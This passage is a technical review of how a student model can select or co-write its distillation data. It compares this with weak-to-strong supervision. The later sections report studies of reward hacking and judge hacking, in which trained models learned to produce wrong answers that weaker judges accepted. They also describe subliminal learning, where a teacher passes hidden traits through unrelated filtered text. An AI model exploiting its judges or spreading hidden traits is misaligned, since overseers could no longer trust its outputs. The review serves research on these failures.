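Scoring with the student can cost more than training it. A training step takes roughly three times as much compute as a forward pass over the same text. If a method makes $F$ forward passes for every example it keeps, and the student trains for $E$ epochs (passes over the selected data), then

$$\frac{\text{compute for scoring}}{\text{compute for training}} \approx \frac{F}{3E}$$

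Choosing the top 5% of a dataset by IFD means scoring 20 examples for each one kept, with two passes per example, so $F$ is 40. With three epochs of training, scoring takes 4.4 times as much compute as training. For GRAPE with ten candidate responses and one epoch, the ratio is 3.3, although Zhang and colleagues point out that their method avoids the gradient calculations that many others require. Selective Reflection-Tuning keeps about two thirds of its examples, so its scoring takes at most about as much compute as its training.

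This is probably practical for a developer with one student. A family of ten students takes ten times as much computation, whereas GPT-2's scores or a teacher's stored likelihoods can be reused for all ten. Scoring again with a second student may also change very little. With WizardLM data, Li and colleagues kept 46,325 examples for their 7-billion-parameter student and 46,064 for the 13-billion-parameter one. They don't report how many examples the two sets share. If the two selections were independent, they would overlap by about 66%, so an overlap near 100% would mean that one set of scores was enough for both students.

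The scores can also become outdated, because Li and colleagues score the data once, before training, and the student changes with every step. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter, since the advantage of familiar answers disappeared for their two largest students as training went on. Scoring again before each epoch would address the problem but multiply the compute needed for scoring.

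Some evidence also suggests that an untrained student's loss is a poor measure of difficulty. Jin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the difficulty of medical problems from 1 to 5. The grades had little relation to an untrained 3-billion-parameter student's loss on the first 100 tokens of each solution. After the researchers shifted the student's weights in a random direction, harder problems had clearly higher losses. A random shift is not training, so this doesn't show that scores become outdated as the student trains, but it weakens the case for requiring the student's original weights for scoring.

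### How much of the gain is specific to the student

A few experiments compare random selection with selection by another model's scores and by the student's own, which roughly shows how much of the gain depends on using the student as the scorer. *BLADE* (2026), which selects individual tokens for further pretraining, reports another such comparison. Llama-2-7B averaged 32.3 with random selection, 37.2 with tokens selected using scores from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and 43.8 with tokens selected using its own scores.

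| Substitute scorer | Gain over random, substitute | Gain over random, student's own scores | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, average of three sizes | 0.18 | 0.35 | 52% |
| TinyLlama | 4.9 | 11.5 | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher, mathematics | 2.6 | 3.7 | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B teacher, mathematics | 0.8 | 2.1 | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher, coding | 1.5 | 1.0 | All |

About half of the gain, and sometimes more, remains when a different model does the scoring, so that part must come from qualities that different models can detect. The rest is an upper limit on the gain specific to the student, because GPT-2 and TinyLlama are also much weaker models and may measure the data less well.

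Some substitutes choose better data than the student does. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) tests a method that compares gradients. In its experiments, Llama-3.2-3B selected better data than the student, the older Llama-2-7B, on three of five tasks, though other substitutes did poorly. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also reports cases where a smaller version of the student selected better data than the full model. How well a model selects data therefore probably depends on more than how closely it matches the student.

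Differences between model families are better evidence for a student-specific effect. *SPICE* (2026) found that Qwen2-7B learned more from data it had selected itself than from data selected by Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), a Qwen model's mixture of data carried over to Llama-3.2-3B, but its choice of individual examples did not. Reusing the full Qwen selection gave no advantage over a stratified baseline (a difference of −0.030, $p$ = 0.45). Keeping Qwen's mixture but recalculating the value of each example with Llama raised the difference to +0.091 ($p$ = 0.007), over five runs. A weak scorer is an unlikely explanation, because the paper's main Qwen model has 8 billion parameters.

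Students from the same model family seem to need much the same data. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the same selected subsets. The subset rankings for the two models had a correlation of 0.82. A developer with several models from one family could therefore reasonably score the data once with the smallest model and rescore it only for a student from another family.

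None of these experiments filters a teacher's rewrites, and Li and colleagues' ablations don't include a version scored by another model. If a different scorer also kept half of their gain over unfiltered revision, using the student itself would add about 1.3 points on AlpacaEval for Alpaca and 2.3 for WizardLM. With one training run per model, differences that small would be very hard to detect.

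## Letting the student help write the data

A student that only accepts or rejects its teacher's responses has no way to get a better one if none of them suits it. Selective Reflection-Tuning gives the student one revision to accept or reject. GRAPE gives it several responses to each instruction, and Hu and colleagues rescore their candidates as the student changes, but in both of these methods the teachers finish writing before the student scores anything.

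Some newer methods let the student influence the text itself. The student's role ranges from affecting only which questions the teacher writes next to writing all the text it trains on.

### Which questions to write next

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, use a student's answers to decide what the teacher should write about. Their method repeats four steps:

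1. The student answers a set of seed questions and computes its average loss on each of its own answers.
2. The 1,000 questions with the highest loss go to the teacher.
3. The teacher writes a new question modelled on each one and solves it step by step.
4. The student starts again from its original weights and trains on the new examples together with those from earlier rounds.

A high loss in step 1 means the student gave low probability to many of the words it generated. The loss on the correct answer, a more obvious measure of difficulty, worked less well.

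Kessler and colleagues tested four students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each on a different mathematics or logic dataset. The students needed 33% to 100% more examples to reach the same accuracy with randomly chosen seed questions than with selected ones. These figures slightly favor selection because they use whichever selection rule did best on each dataset, but the student's own loss was the most reliable rule overall. Having a strong model judge the student's answers cost much more and did no better.

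This rule selects for high loss and GRAPE for low loss, but the two are compatible because GRAPE selects among answers to the same question, whereas Kessler and colleagues select questions and leave the answers to the teacher. A student could well learn most from hard questions with answers in a familiar style.

The student has only loose control over the new questions. The loss on a single seed question did not predict the loss on the question modelled on it well, although groups of harder seeds did produce harder groups of questions. The main experiments also compare the method only with choosing seeds at random, so a developer might do as well by having the teacher write more examples and filtering them.

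### Steering a response as the teacher writes it

*Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the student choose between partial solutions and keeps the questions unchanged. The teacher is QwQ-32B and the student is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

1. The student first trains on 3,000 of the teacher's correct solutions, to learn their format.
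2. The teacher writes 16 versions of the first 4,000 tokens of a new solution.
3. The student computes the perplexity of each version, and the two lowest go forward.
4. The teacher continues from those, with 8 versions of the next part and 4 of each later part. The student selects again after each part.
5. The finished solution with the lowest perplexity joins the training set if its final answer is correct.

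In principle, steering can find good text with far less writing. Suppose a solution has four parts, and each version of a part has an even chance of suiting the student. The chance that all four parts of a solution suit the student is $(1/2)^4$, or 6%. If the teacher writes four complete solutions, the chance that at least one is suitable is $1-(15/16)^4$, or 23%. If it instead writes four versions of each part, and the student always picks a suitable version when one exists, the chance of a suitable solution is $(15/16)^4$, or 77%, for the same amount of text.

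The experiments show little sign of this advantage. The table gives average scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student's own correct solutions | 24.3 |
| Teacher's correct solutions, no selection by the student | 29.0 |
| Random choice instead of lowest perplexity | 31.3 |
| MoRSD, an earlier method that filters finished solutions | 33.1 |
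| Lowest perplexity among finished solutions | 33.7 |
| Lowest perplexity every 4,000 tokens, always 16 versions | 33.7 |
| Lowest perplexity every 4,000 tokens, with 16, 8 and then 4 versions | 34.9 |

He and colleagues emphasize the 5.9-point gain over the teacher's unselected solutions, but the gain over random choice is 3.6 points. Nearly all of the benefit remains when the student chooses only among finished solutions. With 16 candidates each, steering and choosing at the end give the same score. The setup with fewer candidates scores 1.3 points higher, but this is probably noise, since giving the student less choice is unlikely to help. When the student chose every 512, 1,000, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, scores ranged from 29.8 to 31.7, all worse than choosing among finished solutions.

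One reason may be that the selected solutions averaged only about 5,000 tokens. With parts of 4,000 tokens, the student usually makes one choice before the last part. Shorter parts allow more choices, but the perplexity of a short passage may not reliably predict whether the whole solution will be useful.

Steering reduces the teacher's work on long solutions. For a 10,000-token solution, writing 16 complete versions takes 160,000 tokens, while writing 16, 8 and then 4 versions of its parts takes about 104,000. For a 5,000-token solution, steering reduces the total by only about 10%.

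The first stage of training matters more than the timing of the choices. Without it, steering scored 29.1 and unselected teacher solutions scored 26.8, so steering's gain fell from 5.9 points to 2.3. This is further evidence against requiring a student's original weights for scoring, although the first stage also better prepared the student to learn from any data it was given.

Steering also requires control over how the teacher generates text, which companies that sell access to closed models often don't allow. In that case, He and colleagues suggest choosing among finished solutions. When they did this with existing solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the student scored 36.3, compared with 32.6 for a random choice.

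### Writing a response together

Steering changes which of the teacher's words the student trains on, but the teacher still writes all of them. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, have the two models take turns writing the training data. Their student, Qwen3-8B, had already learned to reason at length, and training it on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions to programming problems made it worse. They blame the difference in style. They think the student spends much of its training learning to begin with "We need to solve" instead of "Okay, let's see", and loses some of its existing ability in the process.

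Their method, TESSY, divides a response into capability tokens, such as code and numbers, and style tokens, such as "wait" and "but". The teacher writes the capability tokens and the student writes the style tokens:

1. The student starts the response and writes up to 20 tokens.
2. A small model labels each token as style or capability and cuts the passage at the first capability token.
3. The teacher continues from the cut, also writing up to 20 tokens at a time. A second small model cuts its text at the first style token.
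4. The two models alternate in this way until the reasoning is complete, and the student then writes the final answer.

The teacher still writes about 78% of the tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems the student solved on four programming benchmarks after training on different kinds of data.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
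| None (Qwen3-8B as released) | 55.1 | 49.6 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Teacher writes everything | 41.3 | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Student reasons, teacher writes the answer | 35.3 | 33.1 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| Student writes everything, after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 43.4 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Student writes five responses, teacher picks one | 54.6 | 48.0 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Joint writing | 62.9 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

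Joint writing is the only method that clearly improves the student, and the gains are large. It is less certain that style is the reason. Huang and colleagues say that the student generally gets worse as the teacher writes more of the data, but on the first two benchmarks the student does worst after training on data in which the teacher wrote only the final answers.

The jointly written solutions may also be better. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the two models together scored 11 points higher on OJBench than GPT-OSS-120B did alone. The teacher moved slightly ahead only when it had 64,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that the student's phrasing led the teacher to finish sooner. If so, the teacher-only data probably contained more unfinished solutions, because the study did not filter out wrong or incomplete ones. Repeating the comparison with only correct solutions would help separate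 the effect of style from that of quality.

Much of the damage also seems specific to GPT-OSS, which was one of the worst teachers in Yang and colleagues' comparison because of its clipped, unusual phrasing. Joint writing beat teacher-only data by nearly 17 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, but by 3.5 points with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.1 with a large Qwen3 model.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the match with the student matters. Qwen3-8B scored 1.9 points lower on OJBench when the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B replaced it in writing the data. The more capable model therefore produced less useful text, though the difference is small.

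These results apply mainly to students that are already well trained. GPT-OSS-120B's solutions improved the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had much less ability to lose. Selective Reflection-Tuning also starts from base models, so the harm to the already trained Qwen3-8B is not a reason to expect unfiltered revisions to harm its students.

### The student writes and the teacher grades

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole response and the teacher supplies a correction at every token. This addresses a weakness of all training on a teacher's text. The student learns to continue what the teacher wrote, but when it answers a user, it has to continue its own text, including mistakes the teacher would not have made. An early mistake can then lead to others. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, makes the same case for training the student in the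 contexts it will meet when it is used.

Write $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ for the instruction and the response so far, $p_\theta$ for the student and $p_T$ for the teacher. Training on teacher text minimizes

$$L_{\text{teacher text}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\Big[-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

and the usual form of on-policy distillation minimizes

$$L_{\text{on-policy}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

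The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every possible next token $v$ the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. The most important difference between the two objectives is the source of the response, shown by the subscript on $\mathbb{E}$.

A common shortcut grades only the token the student wrote, using $\log p_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the grade is +0.6. By contrast, reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for a whole answer, which doesn't identify which of several thousand tokens caused a failure.

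The order of the two models inside the KL divergence matters too. Suppose a problem has two equally good methods and the teacher uses each half the time, while the student uses the first 98% of the time. The divergence is 0.60 with the student first, as in the formula above, and 1.27 with the teacher first. Reverse KL, which puts the student first, therefore penalizes a student less for having learned only one good method. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) connects on-policy distillation with reverse KL, and training on teacher text with forward KL, which puts the teacher first. But which model writes the text and which KL direction is used are separate choices, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) trains students with different combinations of the two.

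Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied the approach to language models, testing several divergences and different mixes of the student's text with a fixed dataset. Their teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and their students had 77 million to 800 million. On average, training entirely on the student's own text improved the students 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. The students had already had ordinary fine-tuning, because a teacher's corrections are of little use on text that makes no sense.

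These T5 models are very old, but the method has become much more popular since 2025. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that Thinking Machines Lab matched the results of reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the compute. That comparison is with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that on-policy distillation beats a well-chosen set of teacher responses.

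The more recent *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method succeeds only when the two models have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover, not just a higher benchmark score. Compatibility still matters when the student writes its own training text, because the teacher has to grade text that may be unlike anything it would write.

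*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) finds that as a response grows longer, a poorly matched student's text becomes steadily less typical of the teacher, which weakens the training signal. Its alternative, Semi-OPD, uses stored student responses and has the teacher grade shorter stretches of text. It beat standard on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 model pairs, with accuracy gains of up to 13.6% and training up to 11.4 times as fast. Text from an earlier version of the student may therefore still be useful.

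Storing responses has a drawback when the teacher makes mistakes. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that a stored grade is used repeatedly, so its quality matters more than that of a grade used once.

### A different teacher for each token

*Compatibility Matters* (Wei, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses two teachers and decides at every token which one should grade the student. One rule picks the teacher that is more confident about the next token. Another picks the teacher whose predictions or internal activations are closer to the student's. A third assigns each section of a response to a specialist.

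In one experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. One teacher specialized in kernels and the other in general reasoning. The table shows the percentage of 100 test tasks solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Teacher that grades the student | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 9.6 | 53 |
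| Kernel specialist only | 4.5 | 49 |
| Reasoning model only | 6.1 | 42 |
| Specialist for each section | 9.1 | 46 |
| Teacher closer to the student | 14.3 | 69 |
| More confident teacher | 22.4 | 82 |

Ordinary on-policy distillation made the student worse with either teacher, while choosing the more confident teacher at each token more than doubled its score. This put the student ahead of the kernel specialist, which solved 12.6% of the tasks on one attempt. But the best rule depends on the task. When each prompt combined a mathematics problem with a kernel task, choosing the closer teacher worked best, and on ordinary programming problems neither rule clearly beat using a single teacher.

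Wei and colleagues also warn about badly trained teachers. A confident teacher may be wrong, in which case choosing the more confident one makes matters worse. Choosing the closer teacher fails if its training has pushed it towards undesirable behavior, because then "the student has no choice but to follow the teacher". They didn't test such a teacher, but the warning follows from the objective. The on-policy loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right, so a student can write all of its own training text and still have no influence over what counts as a good answer.

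### Comparisons at equal cost

No study seems to compare these methods directly with accept-or-reject selection with equal resources. The closest is a test with finished solutions by He and colleagues, which shows no clear advantage for steering, but its versions used different amounts of teacher text. Huang and colleagues' selection baseline reverses the roles, so the student writes five responses and the teacher chooses one. Wei and colleagues compare their rules with other forms of on-policy distillation.

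The methods differ enough in how much computation they need from the teacher to affect the result. A teacher must write 80,000 tokens to offer a student 16 finished solutions of 5,000 tokens each. In joint writing, it contributes about 3,900 tokens to a 5,000-token solution, plus whatever the method cuts off. Joint writing could therefore cover up to 20 times as many questions with the same amount of teacher text, although Huang and colleagues say engineering constraints still keep their system slower than it could be in theory. In on-policy distillation, the teacher writes nothing, but it has to process new student responses throughout training unless the developer stores them.

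Selection can also take little extra computation if the candidates already exist. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* trains students on attempts saved from a teacher's own reinforcement learning, first on correct answers to easy problems and then on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to harder ones. On average, the students did about as well as those trained on newly written solutions, and the teacher didn't have to write another 58.3 million tokens of mathematics and 17.6 million of code. For a developer who has saved such attempts, a method that requires new text would have to produce a noticeably better student to justify the extra computation.

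## Student selection compared with weak-to-strong supervision

When a student rejects a revision, it overrules a more capable model. People face much the same problem when they supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. Methods of scalable oversight usually help the supervisor, for example by having a second model look for flaws in the first one's answer or by splitting a large task into parts small enough to check.

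In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead tested how much a stronger model could learn from a supervisor that was given no help.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Their experiments at OpenAI used small models in place of human supervisors:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
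2. Fine-tune a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

Papers in this field often call the larger model the student, since it is the one in training. "Strong model" is a safer name, because in a rewriting pipeline the student is the weaker of the two. The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

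$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 72% after training on the supervisor's labels, and the same model scores 84% after training on correct labels. The PGR is 12/24, or 0.5.

Burns and colleagues found about the same when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks. They explain that the strong model already understands the task from pretraining, so the labels only have to bring out what it knows. Results were much worse when they trained a reward model on ChatGPT data.

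On the language tasks, they raised the PGR to nearly 0.8 by adding a term to the loss that rewards the strong model for trusting itself:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the strong model's prediction, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, and $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the strong model's own prediction rounded to yes or no. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the strong model gives it 0.9, the first term moves the prediction down towards 0.3 and the second moves it up towards 1. The second term helps because the strong model is more likely to be right when it and the weak label disagree.

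Newer methods have recovered much more of the gap than the GPT-4 experiments did. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one in predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

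The second figure probably overstates how close the problem is to a solution. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time, which makes it easier to fit a method to one test. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with production data, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to get a clear enough signal from the model, and think richer ways of scoring might work.

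### Weak judges of stronger models

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the weak model never receives the strong model's outputs. Student selection is more like using a weak model to judge which of a stronger model's answers to reward.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw each solution but had no answer key. The strong model soon learned to exploit errors in its reward, which is called reward hacking. It wrote wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

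Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, a second copy of the strong model that writes arguments against the solution before the judge decides. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the strong model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. The critiques needed a word limit because without one they grew longer and won almost every time, even when the solution was correct.

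In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate in only three pairs, where the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critics were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked what the critics said. In the other two, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges mostly repeated the critics' objections without checking them.

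A model can fool stronger judges as well as weak ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, mostly with judges larger than the models themselves. One 0.5-billion-parameter model had a judge six times its size. Over 150 training steps, the share of its test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In another example, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang attributes this to judges scoring plausibility instead of correctness when they have no reference answer.

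### Who decides and who learns

| Arrangement | Who writes | Who decides | Standard | Who trains on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student selection | Teacher (stronger) | Scores computed with the student (weaker) | How predictable the text is to the student | The weaker model |
| Weak-to-strong training | Weak supervisor writes the labels | Weak supervisor | Its best guess at the right answer | The stronger model |
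| Weak judge | Strong model | Weak judge | Whether the answer seems correct | The stronger model |
| Weak judge with a critic | Strong model writes the answer and the criticism | Weak judge | Whether the answer still seems correct after criticism | The stronger model |

Student selection and the weak judge both let a weaker model decide which of a stronger model's outputs to accept, but they have little else in common. A judge tries to tell whether an answer is correct, even if it often fails, while IFD, r-IFD and likelihood don't measure correctness. Li and colleagues want data that suits the student, and they never present their method as a way to supervise the teacher.

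One advantage of student selection over weak-to-strong supervision is that the teacher can't learn to exploit the student's choices, because its weights don't change in response to them. If a developer trained the teacher to get more of its revisions accepted, the student's scores would become a reward, and the teacher would probably learn to exploit them. r-IFD falls when a response quotes its instruction, and average surprisal falls when a response repeats itself, so both would be easy to game. Wang's models began to fool most of their judges within about 50 steps.

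A student's disagreement with its supervisor also means something different when the student is the more capable model. Overlap Density, one of the agents' methods in Wen and colleagues' experiment, resembles student selection in that the model being trained helps choose its own data. It scores each weak label partly by whether the strong model's internal representations place the example near others with the same label, then keeps the top half. The PGR was 0.75, far above the researchers' 0.23. A label that looks out of place to the stronger model may well be wrong, whereas a weaker student may find a revision out of place because it doesn't know the subject.

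### Two revisions that differ in one date

Suppose the instruction is "Write a short history of the Suez Canal", and a teacher writes two fluent revisions of 300 tokens each. They differ only in the year the canal opened. One correctly gives 1869, and the other gives 1859, the year construction began. Assume that each year is a single token and that the student gives 1869 a probability of 0.30 and 1859 a probability of 0.20. Assume also that the other 299 tokens have the same probabilities in both revisions, with a total surprisal of 200 and ranks that add up to 600.

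| Score | True date | False date | Revision chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal (GRAPE prefers low) | 0.6707 | 0.6720 | True |
| IFD | Same | Same | Tie |
| r-IFD | Same | Same | Tie |
| Rank-Surprisal Ratio (prefers low) | 2.987 | 2.986 | False |

IFD doesn't separate the revisions because the instruction doesn't help to predict the year once the canal's name has appeared. The false date raises perplexity by the same factor with and without the instruction, so the ratio stays the same. r-IFD measures how easy it is to guess the instruction from the response, and both revisions are obviously short histories of the Suez Canal, so it doesn't separate them either. In practice, the dates might change either score slightly, but in no particular direction.

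The Rank-Surprisal Ratio selects the false date because it favors tokens that are plausible but not the student's first choice, and a common mistake is that kind of token.

Likelihood favors the correct revision in this example, but only slightly. Two real revisions would also differ in wording. If those differences gave the gap between their average losses a standard deviation of 0.05, the student would choose the revision with the true date about 51% of the time. Scoring only the date would give a clearer preference, but a student with the wrong belief would keep the mistake, as with the capital of Australia. The same problem applies to safety, since a dangerous dose of a medicine can differ from a safe one by a single digit.

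*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) compares likelihood with a direct estimate of correctness as ways to select a weak model's answers for training stronger models. The weak model answered multiple-choice questions. One rule kept the answers to which it had assigned the highest probability. Another used a small network, trained on a different benchmark with known answers, to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether each answer was correct. The table shows the stronger models' average accuracy on five tests.

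| Training data | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 77.3 | 79.4 |
| Random weak answers | 74.7 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Weak answers with the highest probability | 75.1 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Weak answers most likely to be correct, according to the network | 80.9 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Correct answers | 81.2 | 85.2 | 87.0 |

Choosing by probability did about as well as choosing at random, while choosing by predicted correctness came close to using the correct answers. The advantage was large for OLMo2-13B and about one point for the Qwen models. The weak model in this test scored its own answers, whereas a student scores a teacher's text, so the result applies only indirectly to student selection. But it shows that probability can be a poor guide to truth even when the same model's activations contain better information.

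PGR can be high even without training. With a weak-model score of 43.1% and a ceiling of 81.2%, the untrained OLMo2-13B would already have a PGR of 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement over the untrained strong model. By their measure, probability recovers 18% of the possible gain for OLMo2-13B and predicted correctness recovers 96%.

### Checking answers before the student chooses

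Some of the strongest results for student selection come from experiments in which the student could not choose a wrong answer, because the researchers had already removed invalid ones. Zhang and colleagues did this in GRAPE's controlled experiment, and Hu and colleagues did it for mathematics questions. Zhang and colleagues did not filter the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 data this way, and Hu and colleagues describe no such filter for open-ended instructions.

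It makes sense to use the check to identify right answers and the student's score to choose which of them the student should learn from.

The order makes a difference to the cost. Suppose each question has ten candidates, three of them wrong, and the student's ranking has nothing to do with correctness. Checking every candidate first takes ten checks per question. Checking only the student's favorite takes one, but 30% of the questions end up with no answer. A better method is to go down the student's ranking until a candidate passes. With seven correct candidates out of ten, this takes an average of

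$$\frac{10+1}{7+1} = 1.375$$

checks per question, and it always selects the same answer as checking all ten first.

Checking won't necessarily raise benchmark scores. When Yang and colleagues removed wrong mathematics solutions wherever they could, their student models' average accuracy fell slightly. A long solution can contain a lot of useful reasoning before it goes wrong, whereas a false date has no such benefit. Checking the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked, and some texts, such as a short history of the Suez Canal, have no final answer. For these, a developer would have to compare individual claims with a reliable source, which takes more work and catches fewer errors.

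### Hidden traits in a teacher's text

Even a perfect check for truth could miss some of what a student learns from its teacher. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass on a preference to a student through text unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. The teacher in these experiments is usually the same model as the student with an added trait, and it isn't stronger than the student.

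van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with Cloud and colleagues' code:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a particular animal, such as an owl.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 lists of numbers.
3. A filter removes replies that contain anything except correctly formatted numbers, and 10,000 of the rest become the training set.
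4. A fresh copy of the same model, without the prompt, trains on these lists.
5. The researchers ask the new model for its favorite animal and compare it with a control that trained on numbers from an ordinary copy.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that, in the original experiments, traits passed through filtered computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

The effect can be very large. When van der Weijden and colleagues used politicians instead of animals, a Qwen2.5-7B student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely distinguish numbers from a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones. But the results varied a lot. For a few animals, the student became less likely to name the teacher's favorite. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers, and Ministral 8B showed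 almost no effect.

Cloud and colleagues theorize that the teacher and student must start from the same weights for a trait to transfer. Adding a trait moves the teacher's weights slightly in some direction. If the student starts from the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher on any text tends to move it in a similar direction, even if the text never mentions the trait. They found no transfer in their experiments with independently initialized models.

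The condition now looks too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted a transfer when the student named the animal with higher probability than any control did.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
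|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared model, but it is far stronger with one. In a second model family, OLMo, the medians were closer together, at 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both the starting weights and the pretraining data differed.

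*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices instead of all of a model's weights. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained every weight of a Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

Having the student write its own training text doesn't prevent transfer either. Tang and colleagues tested on-policy distillation and filtered out any text that mentioned the animal. The student still acquired the preference from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the student's words. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

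### Whether selection could spread hidden traits

Nobody seems to have tested whether a student's choice among teachers makes subliminal learning more or less likely, so any answer is an inference from related results.

The main concern is that familiarity scores tend to favor related teachers. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, choosing the answers that would change a Llama student least would more than double the Llama teacher's share of the training data compared with random choice, which would matter if that teacher had a hidden trait. The risk would be greatest with a teacher tuned from the student's own base model, such as Gemma-2-2b-it teaching Gemma-2-2B. Models that merely belong to the same family often have different starting weights. When Tang and colleagues paired Pythia models of different sizes, the median increase was only 1.9 points.

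Selecting among one teacher's texts could have the opposite effect. A trait presumably appears in the text as small departures from what the original model would have written. A student that still has the original weights would assign slightly lower probability to those departures, so a rule that favors probable text might remove some of them. It is unclear which effect is larger.

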